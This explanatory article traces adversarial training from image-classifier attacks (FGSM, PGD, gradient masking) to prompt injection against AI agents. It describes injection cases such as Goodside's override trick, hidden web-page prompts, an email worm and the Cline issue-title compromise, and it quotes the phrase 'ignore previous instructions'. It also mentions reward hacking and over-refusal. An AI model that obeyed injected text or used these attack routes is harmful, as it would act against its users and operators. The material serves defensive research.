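# Adversarial training against prompt injection, from image classifiers to AI agents

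## Injected instructions and the idea of training against them

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, developers attack the model and teach it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. Researchers developed the method between 2013 and 2017 on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Developers now apply it to large language models and to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can read email, browse web pages and run commands for a user. For these systems, the attack is usually prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in material the model will read to make the model act against its user or its operator (whoever runs the application).

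For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise the day's messages. One message, from a stranger, looks like a meeting notice but ends with a request to forward the latest message from the user's bank to an outside address. A human secretary would find this request odd and would probably mention it, but a language model that can send email may just forward the bank's message.

### One sequence of tokens

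A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In the inbox example, the software around the model assembles this sequence from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. After the assistant calls the tool that reads mail, the sequence also includes the full text of the messages. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, describes the last step. A library function wraps each piece in markers that show its role, joins the pieces into one string and converts the string into tokens.

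A stranger's sentence in an email reaches the model in the same form as the user's own text, separated from it only by a few markers. Developers can train a model to heed the markers, but nothing in the computation forces it to. A well-written library stops text inside an email from closing its own section and opening a new one in the user's name, but an attacker can still type something that resembles the markers, and the imitation sometimes works.

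Chat models learn to obey instructions through training. Developers fine-tune them (train them further, on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to comply with requests, which can appear anywhere in the input, as Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They set up Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, as an email client, with a system prompt that forbade it to act on requests found in emails. When asked to summarize a friendly email about a team-building event that asked for a confirmation in reply, the model called the function that sends email. The email was not an attack, and its request was meant for the user.

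### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The programmer Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, for a trick that Riley Goodside had shown the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the directions and print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

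Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which a website inserts a visitor's input into a database command and the input contains a command of its own. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architectures of the time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. A database processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should design systems assuming that the model can be confused. His argument leaves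 open the empirical question of how far training can reduce the success rate of attacks.

Goodside's trick is a direct injection, in which the person typing into the application overrides the operator's instructions. The stranger's email is an indirect injection, which arrives through third-party data. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon.

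The difference between jailbreaks and injected instructions matters for training. A jailbreak asks for something objectionable, so a model can learn to recognise it by its content. "Forward the latest message from my bank" is a legitimate instruction if the user gives it, and only its source makes it an attack. Zverev and colleagues therefore argue that safety training aimed at harmful requests does not address prompt injection. In practice attackers combine the two techniques, for example by planting an email that contains a jailbreak.

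Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built mock applications on OpenAI models with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding text in the comments of a web page that it was reading. One hidden prompt led Bing Chat to coax a user into revealing their name. In the mock email client, an incoming message made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, so the text acted as a kind of computer worm. Bing Chat's filter blocked certain prompts when a user typed them, but not when the assistant read them on a page. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were feasible, but Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often they work. Their injections into the code assistant GitHub Copilot became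 much less effective inside larger programs.

A well-documented incident outside the laboratory involved Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) filed on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), explains how instructions in an issue's title could lead the agent to run an attacker's code. The agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker could flood the cache until GitHub evicted the genuine files, plant altered ones under the same names, and wait for the nightly job to load them and expose its publishing credentials.

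The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but when replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February somebody used the token Cline had missed to release a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users had not asked for. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version. Rizwan describes the injection route but does not state outright that the attacker used it. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* suggests so, since it includes test issues that an attacker's account opened and closed by 31 January, before Khan published the flaw. The harm was slight compared with what Khan described in *Clinejection*, where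 he said the flaw could have delivered malware to millions of developers.

### Training on attacks

Many defences sit outside the model. A detector, usually a smaller classifier, scans each email and blocks any that look like attacks; a filter removes the suspicious passage and lets the rest through. The application can also put delimiters around untrusted data (third-party text that the model should use as information but not obey) or repeat the user's request after it. Other designs restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read, and David C emphasises these most. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested a simple version in which the model picks the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data. An assistant that has picked only the reading tool cannot forward the bank's message. The restriction doesn't help if the user asked the assistant to answer the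 day's mail, because that task also needs the sending tool. In 17% of their test cases, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack.

Adversarial training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In a rough version for the inbox example, developers would first search for a wording of the planted email that makes the current model forward the bank's message. They would pair that email with the right response, an ordinary summary, and adjust the weights to make the summary more likely and the forwarding less likely. Then they would search again against the adjusted model, because the old wording may have stopped working and a new one may have started to. Chen and colleagues describe the method as attacking the latest checkpoint (the most recent saved state of the model) at each step and training on the result. Mathematically,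 this is a min-max problem, in which the attacker raises the model's error and training lowers it.

Training on a fixed list of known attacks takes less work. Developers collect injections once, pair them with correct responses and fine-tune the model on them. But the attacks stay the same while the model changes, and the model can learn to handle them all by spotting a superficial cue, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions", that the next attacker will leave out. A longer list does not necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* describes a small experiment in which agents retrained on the larger of two attack collections were easier to hijack in three of four tests, perhaps because the collection consisted largely of rewordings.

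### What the attacker knows

The same distinction applies to testing. In a static attack, the tester fixes the attack in advance, without regard to the defence it will meet. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. Suppose the email assistant repeats the user's request after every message it reads. This may well defeat a stock injection, but an attacker who knows about the repetition can write an email that tells the assistant to ignore later instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that the defence would survive such an attack. They also observe that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any one attack.

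*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much more often new attacks can succeed than known ones. CAISI staff tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which had a good record against known injections. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they then developed new attacks against the same model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

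Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can calculate how changing each token of the email would shift the output. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as is usual when attacking a commercial product. Attackers may also know more or less about the victim. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a message that addressed the model and the user by name, the right names raised the success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, while a wrong user name cut it to 23.2%. Chen and colleagues let their attacker know the user's prompt, the surrounding data and the format of the markers, which is a sensible way to test a defence because it favours the attacker.

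### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal. In the inbox example, a case counts as a success if the bank's message goes out. Testing only one attempt per case makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can easily send a second email. ASR@k therefore counts a case as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 63% when p is 1% and k is 100.

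| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column is realistic, since Chen and colleagues report ASR@800. However, real attempts are not independent draws at one common rate. CAISI ran five malicious tasks 25 times each and saw the average success rate rise from 57% to 80% over repeated attempts. Independent attempts at 57% would have brought it to practically 100%. The average covered some tasks that usually succeeded and others that rarely did, and repetition adds little when the model almost always resists an attack. An attacker who learns from each failure, on the other hand, can do better than the formula predicts. ASR@k therefore depends on how the attempts were made as well as how many there were.

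Security must also be weighed against utility, meaning how well the model does its legitimate work. An assistant that refuses to open any email is secure but useless. Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility both without attacks and under attack. The second measurement captures a failure that ASR misses, where a detector protects the user by discarding a flagged message but also loses whatever the user needed from it. Over-refusal means declining or abandoning legitimate work because harmless input looks suspicious.

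AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is one of two tests that recur throughout the research. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and pairs 97 user tasks with planted malicious ones to make 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. Ordinary program code checks afterwards whether, for example, an email was sent or money was transferred, because the same injection might also manipulate a language model acting as judge.

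SEP, from Zverev and colleagues, tests whether a model separates instructions from data. Each of its 9,160 cases contains a stray question, such as what a group of crows is called, which the testers place once among the instructions and once in the data. The separation score counts only the cases where the model's output contains the answer ("murder") when the question is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases where the output does not contain the answer when the question is in the data. Later work on defences, such as *ASIDE* (2025), uses the same score. SEP's questions are harmless and nobody optimises them, so a high score is no evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

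Before any mitigation, the nine models that Zverev and colleagues tested scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Greater capability did not help. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. Debenedetti and colleagues also found more capable models easier to attack, partly because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Both studies tested models available in 2024. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a more recent contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models. How often the attacks succeeded differed sharply between models, with no uniform relation to capability, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

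## Training image classifiers on attacked images, 2013–2017

Researchers studied this kind of contest on spam filters long before language models could read email. Spammers padded their messages with innocent words, and the people who ran the filters had to keep rebuilding the filters by hand. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described the problem in *Adversarial Classification* as a game between a classifier and an adversary who manipulates its input. They worked out the spammer's best strategy and built a filter that was optimal against it. In their spam experiments, such a filter could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. However, they assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which real spammers rarely do.

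### Changes too small to see

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of pixel brightness values and computes a probability for each label. Its loss on a picture grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. During training, developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. They then adjust every weight a little to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same method to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, then change the picture to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed.

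Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used pixel gradients to test the common assumption that a tiny change to a picture will not change its label. They took a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

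Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum, c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS. The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes the wrong label more likely. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method tries different values of c to find the one that gives the smallest successful change.

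Szegedy and colleagues were able to alter every sample they tried so that the network misclassified it, and this worked on every network they studied. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. They altered a variety of pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was below 1% of the pixel range, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals.

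Random noise was much less effective than targeted changes at causing errors. In tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable. Targeted changes about a sixteenth of that size made a classifier wrong every time.

Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues made them for one MNIST network and tested them on another with wider layers, which misclassified 6.6% of them. The first network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the wider one. These rates are modest, but random noise of a larger average size fooled neither network. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker without access to a model prepare the attack on a model of their own.

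Szegedy and colleagues also made the first attempt to train on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the ordinary training data. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% and about 1.3% for networks trained with two standard ways of preventing overfitting. These are error rates on ordinary digits, so they do not show whether the network became harder to attack. The improvement appeared only when they altered the outputs of the network's internal layers as well as the pictures. Because every example needed its own L-BFGS search, the method was too slow for wide use.

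### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had at first suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps together with overfitting.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by moving every pixel by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.25, the score shifts by 19.6. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel and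 the typical shift is only about 0.7. This is why changes too small to notice in any one pixel can together have a large effect, while random noise of the same size does not.

Neural networks are not linear, but developers design them to behave nearly linearly because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as a linear function in the neighbourhood of the picture, which gives an attack that needs only one gradient:

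x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0). This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The size of an attack is the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so the images the attacker may use form a box around the original.

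With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error of an MNIST network to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The linear view also suggests that adversarial examples often transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task may end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a deep network to a simple linear-style classifier. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that linearity does not explain all the errors that models share.

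### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with weights (2, −1) gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score 2x₁ − x₂. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The input is (0.6, 0.2), the correct label is +1, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.25.

Before the attack, the score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is also 1.0. The logistic loss, a common training loss for two-way classifiers, is ln(1 + e^−margin), which here is 0.313.

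The attacker lowers the first coordinate to 0.35 because its weight is positive, and raises the second to 0.45 because its weight is negative. The new score is 2 × 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.25, and the loss rises to 0.576. The margin has fallen by 0.75, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.25 × 3). No other permitted change raises the loss more, because FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. The classifier still gives the right answer, but an attacker allowed to change each coordinate by more than 1/3 could reverse it.

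### Training on half-attacked data

Because FGSM needs only one extra gradient, developers can generate new attacks throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixed loss, with equal weight on the original picture and its attacked version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x_adv, y)

They recomputed the attacked images, x_adv, at each training step using the model's current weights. In their MNIST experiments, this training reduced the error on both ordinary and attacked digits.

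| MNIST error rate | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, original network | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Ordinary digits, larger network | 1.14% | 0.78% |
| FGSM digits, ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 17.9% |

Training on random noise did not protect networks as well as adversarial training. Two networks trained on noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM digits. The adversarially trained network was still highly confident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked digits it misclassified.

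Attacks made on the original network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, while attacks made on the adversarially trained network fooled it only 17.9% of the time. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who has a network's weights should do at least as well as one who prepares the attack on a different network. The gap was small, but later researchers found a much larger one.

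### How one-step training misled researchers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the method to train Inception v3, a much bigger network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced half of the pictures in each training batch with attacked versions. They chose ε at random for each picture, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value.

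When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it was more accurate on attacked pictures (87.0%, with ε = 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) than on ordinary ones (76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change it makes to a picture, and the change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to read the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

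They avoided label leaking by using an attack that does not use the correct label. It changes the picture in one step towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. On pictures attacked this way at ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) later reported label leaking even in a network whose training attacks did not use the true labels, so the remedy may not always work.

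The improvement nearly disappeared against a stronger, iterative attack, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. At ε = 16, an iterative version of the least-likely-label attack cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They were somewhat reassured that iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks, which seemed to offer some protection against attackers without access to the weights.

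Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network trained on a one-step attack can reach a low training loss without becoming robust. Training lowers the loss on the pictures that the attack produces. This can happen because the network becomes robust, so that no picture in the box causes a high loss, or because its loss becomes sharply curved around each training picture, so that the gradient there no longer points towards the damaging changes. In the second case, FGSM produces nearly harmless pictures, and the training loss is low even though damaging pictures remain in the box. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour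 its designer did not intend.

They found strong evidence of masking in Kurakin's Inception v3 network. It misclassified 22.0% of ordinary pictures and only 26.6% of pictures from the one-step attack. When they moved each picture a small distance in a random direction before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within the same limit, the error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move reached only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a first step along the gradient. Pictures prepared on a different network, Inception v4, fooled the trained network 36.3% of the time, also more than the one-step attack computed on the trained network itself.

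The gradients were larger on average than in a network without adversarial training, but they pointed the wrong way. Attacks made with them were also weaker against other networks, including undefended ones, so the training had damaged the attack itself as well as teaching the network to handle one kind of attack. Adding a random first step during training did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate on the attack it had trained on, but only 18.0% accurate against a 20-step attack.

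Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training attacks on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so that the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. For Inception v3, this lowered the highest error rate across a range of transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. Another network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers did not have the weights. But the method gave no additional protection against white-box iterative attacks. Resisting those requires training with a better search for the most damaging image within the allowed range of changes.

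### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with a definition of what a robust classifier should achieve, and only then chose an attack and a training method. Their formula is:

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ is the list of the network's weights, which the developer controls.
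- x is a picture and y its correct label, drawn together from the distribution D of pictures the classifier is meant to handle.
- δ is the change the attacker adds to the picture.
- S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For most of the experiments it contains every δ that alters no pixel by more than ε.
- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the network's loss on the altered picture, measured against the original label.
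- E is the average over pictures and labels from D. In practice, developers average over training examples.
- ρ(θ) is therefore the average loss when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture.

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. The maximum is on the inside because the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights and can choose a different δ for each picture. In the worked example, the inner maximum for weights (2, −1) is 0.576, and training would adjust the weights to reduce it.

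Mądry and colleagues point out that earlier methods fit the same formula. FGSM estimates the inner maximum in one step, and training on FGSM pictures uses that rough estimate in place of the real maximum. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, a developer can promise that no change in S will fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. That promise doesn't cover changes outside S, such as those allowed by a larger ε. Choosing S is relatively easy for pictures, because a small change to every pixel leaves the content intact. Researchers who later applied the formula to language models had to find a comparable set of permitted texts.

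### Projected gradient descent

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for optimisation within limits. The attacker climbs the loss, so the method is strictly speaking descent on the negative loss. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the box around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
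3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the box. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and use the final picture as the attack.

As a formula, each round computes

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

where x_t is the picture after t rounds and Π is the projection back into the box. FGSM relies on the gradient at the original picture, whereas PGD computes a new one wherever it has arrived. If the loss is curved near the original picture, PGD can move out of the curved region and correct its course.

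One step is enough to attack a linear classifier, but the worked example can still show how the multi-step attack works. With α = 0.1 and starting from the original input instead of a random point, the attack reaches the worst corner of the box in three steps.

| Round | Input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.20) | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.30) | 0.70 | 0.403 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
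| 3 | (0.35, 0.45) | 0.25 | 0.576 |

The third step would have reached (0.30, 0.50), but the projection returned both coordinates to the edge of the box.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst picture for a deep network. The loss has many separate peaks inside the box, and the method may stop at a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at clearly different pictures, but the final losses for any one image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers.

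From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will find much worse pictures than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it. The evidence supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, there could be an isolated, much higher peak that random restarts would miss. A low loss under PGD is therefore good evidence of robustness, but it doesn't guarantee it, as a low true maximum would.

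### Why training on the worst case works

Once PGD has found an attacked picture, the developer treats it as an ordinary training picture with the original label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts them. This does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which picture is worst, and the gradient at the old picture does not account for that change.

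Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss on one picture over all changes in S. The theorem requires S to be compact (for a box, this means that it is bounded and includes its edges). It also requires the loss to be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously with both the weights and the attacker's change. If exactly one change δ* gives the highest loss, then

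∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst picture. The attacker's reaction to a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on this loss, because δ* already maximized it. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the worst-case loss, unless the gradient is zero.

In the worked example, the margin under the worst attack is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Its derivative with respect to the weights is (0.6 − 0.25, 0.2 + 0.25) = (0.35, 0.45), which is the attacked input. One training step at that input, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.15, −0.80) and raises the worst-case margin from 0.25 to 0.39. The same step at the original input would give weights of about (2.16, −0.95) and a worst-case margin of 0.33. Training on the attacked input shrinks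 the second weight more, so an attack on the second coordinate lowers the margin less.

Real networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, because many of their units output zero for negative inputs, which makes the loss non-differentiable at some points. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on those points.

A more serious difficulty is that PGD finds local peaks in the loss, but the theorem requires the highest point. The paper therefore considers a smaller region in which the local peak is the highest point. The training step then lowers the worst-case loss within that region, but it may leave the loss elsewhere in the box unchanged or raise it.

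The theorem is also weaker when several changes to an image tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any one of them will lower the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it. The opposite step may not lower it, because a step that reduces the loss on one tied change can increase the loss on another. The practical case for the method therefore depends on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

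### Larger networks

Solving the min-max problem is only useful if the resulting loss is low, which depends on the network's capacity, roughly its size. A robust classifier has to separate the whole boxes around the pictures, not just the individual pictures as an ordinary classifier does, so the boundary between classes may need a much more complicated shape.

Mądry and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a very small network. Small networks trained on PGD attacks gave the same answer for every picture, although networks of the same size could learn to read ordinary digits. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked pictures fell. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard network with a version ten times as wide. After PGD training, the wider network was more accurate on ordinary pictures (87.3% against 79.4%) and slightly more accurate under a 20-step PGD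 attack (45.8% against 43.7%).

Kurakin and colleagues had also found that adversarially trained networks became more robust as they grew, which made reasonable their suggestion that iterative training needed larger networks. But size alone did not protect the wide CIFAR-10 network, which after ordinary training was 95.2% accurate on unaltered pictures and 3.5% under the 20-step attack.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

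For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained against a PGD attack with 40 steps of size 0.01. An ordinary network of the same design fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM. The PGD-trained network was 98.8% accurate on ordinary digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under the 40-step attack. A stronger attack, with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, reduced its accuracy only to 89.3%. Attacks prepared on a separately trained copy left accuracy at 95.7% or higher. Such transferred attacks are normally less effective than direct ones, as they were here, but Tramèr and colleagues saw the reverse with gradient masking.

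For CIFAR-10, the limit was ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. This is about 3% of the range, roughly a tenth of the relative change allowed on MNIST. Training used seven steps of size 2. The results for the wide network show how misleading FGSM can be for training and testing.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
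| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would choose the network in the second row, which PGD fools on nearly every picture. Mądry and colleagues point out the same mistake in a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. No classifier could be that accurate, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey.

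The PGD-trained network is much more robust than the other two, but an attacker can still fool it on more than half of the pictures. It is also about eight percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than a normally trained network. Mądry and colleagues called its robustness far from satisfactory and hoped that larger networks would improve it.

The better MNIST result is partly due to the data. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so a classifier can remove most small changes by rounding each pixel to one or the other. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust network, the first layer had learned something similar. It used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these compared single pixels with a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues argue that converting the pixels to black and white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, and that this may explain why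 success on MNIST was hard to repeat on ImageNet. However, when Mądry and colleagues built the learned features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image, so the features seem to work only in the right combination. Even so, MNIST is weak evidence about harder tasks, which have no such simple cleaning step.

The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply when Mądry and colleagues raised ε above the 0.3 used in training. They published their code and invited others to attack both networks.

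### The cost of each training step

In ordinary training, each step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. PGD training adds a forward and backward pass for every attack step, because the gradient with respect to the pixels changes whenever the picture does. The attack steps must run one after another, since each starts from the picture the previous one produced. With k attack steps, a training step therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as usual.

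| Training method | Attack steps | Approximate cost per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1× |
| FGSM | 1 | 2× |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 settings | 7 | 8× |
| PGD, MNIST settings | 40 | 41× |

These figures are slightly too high, because the attack passes do not need gradients for the weights. They also leave out the extra computation for the larger networks that robust training requires. Developers cannot avoid computing new attacks by reusing old ones, because the weights keep changing. Mądry and colleagues saved some computation by running PGD from only one starting point each time. One was enough because training returns to every picture many times and picks a new starting point each time.

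One-step training remained attractive after its failures were known because multi-step training takes much more computation. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed adding terms to the training loss to discourage gradient masking, so that training with a one-step attack could produce a network that also resists multi-step attacks.

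## What later work on image classifiers found about the limits

PGD training was slow and gave only partial protection on CIFAR-10, so researchers looked for alternatives. By early 2018 some were reporting much higher robustness, but most of their defences failed once somebody designed an attack for them.

### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who proposed these defences argued that they withstood white-box attackers, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. In Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 network, the masking had instead developed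 during training. New attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

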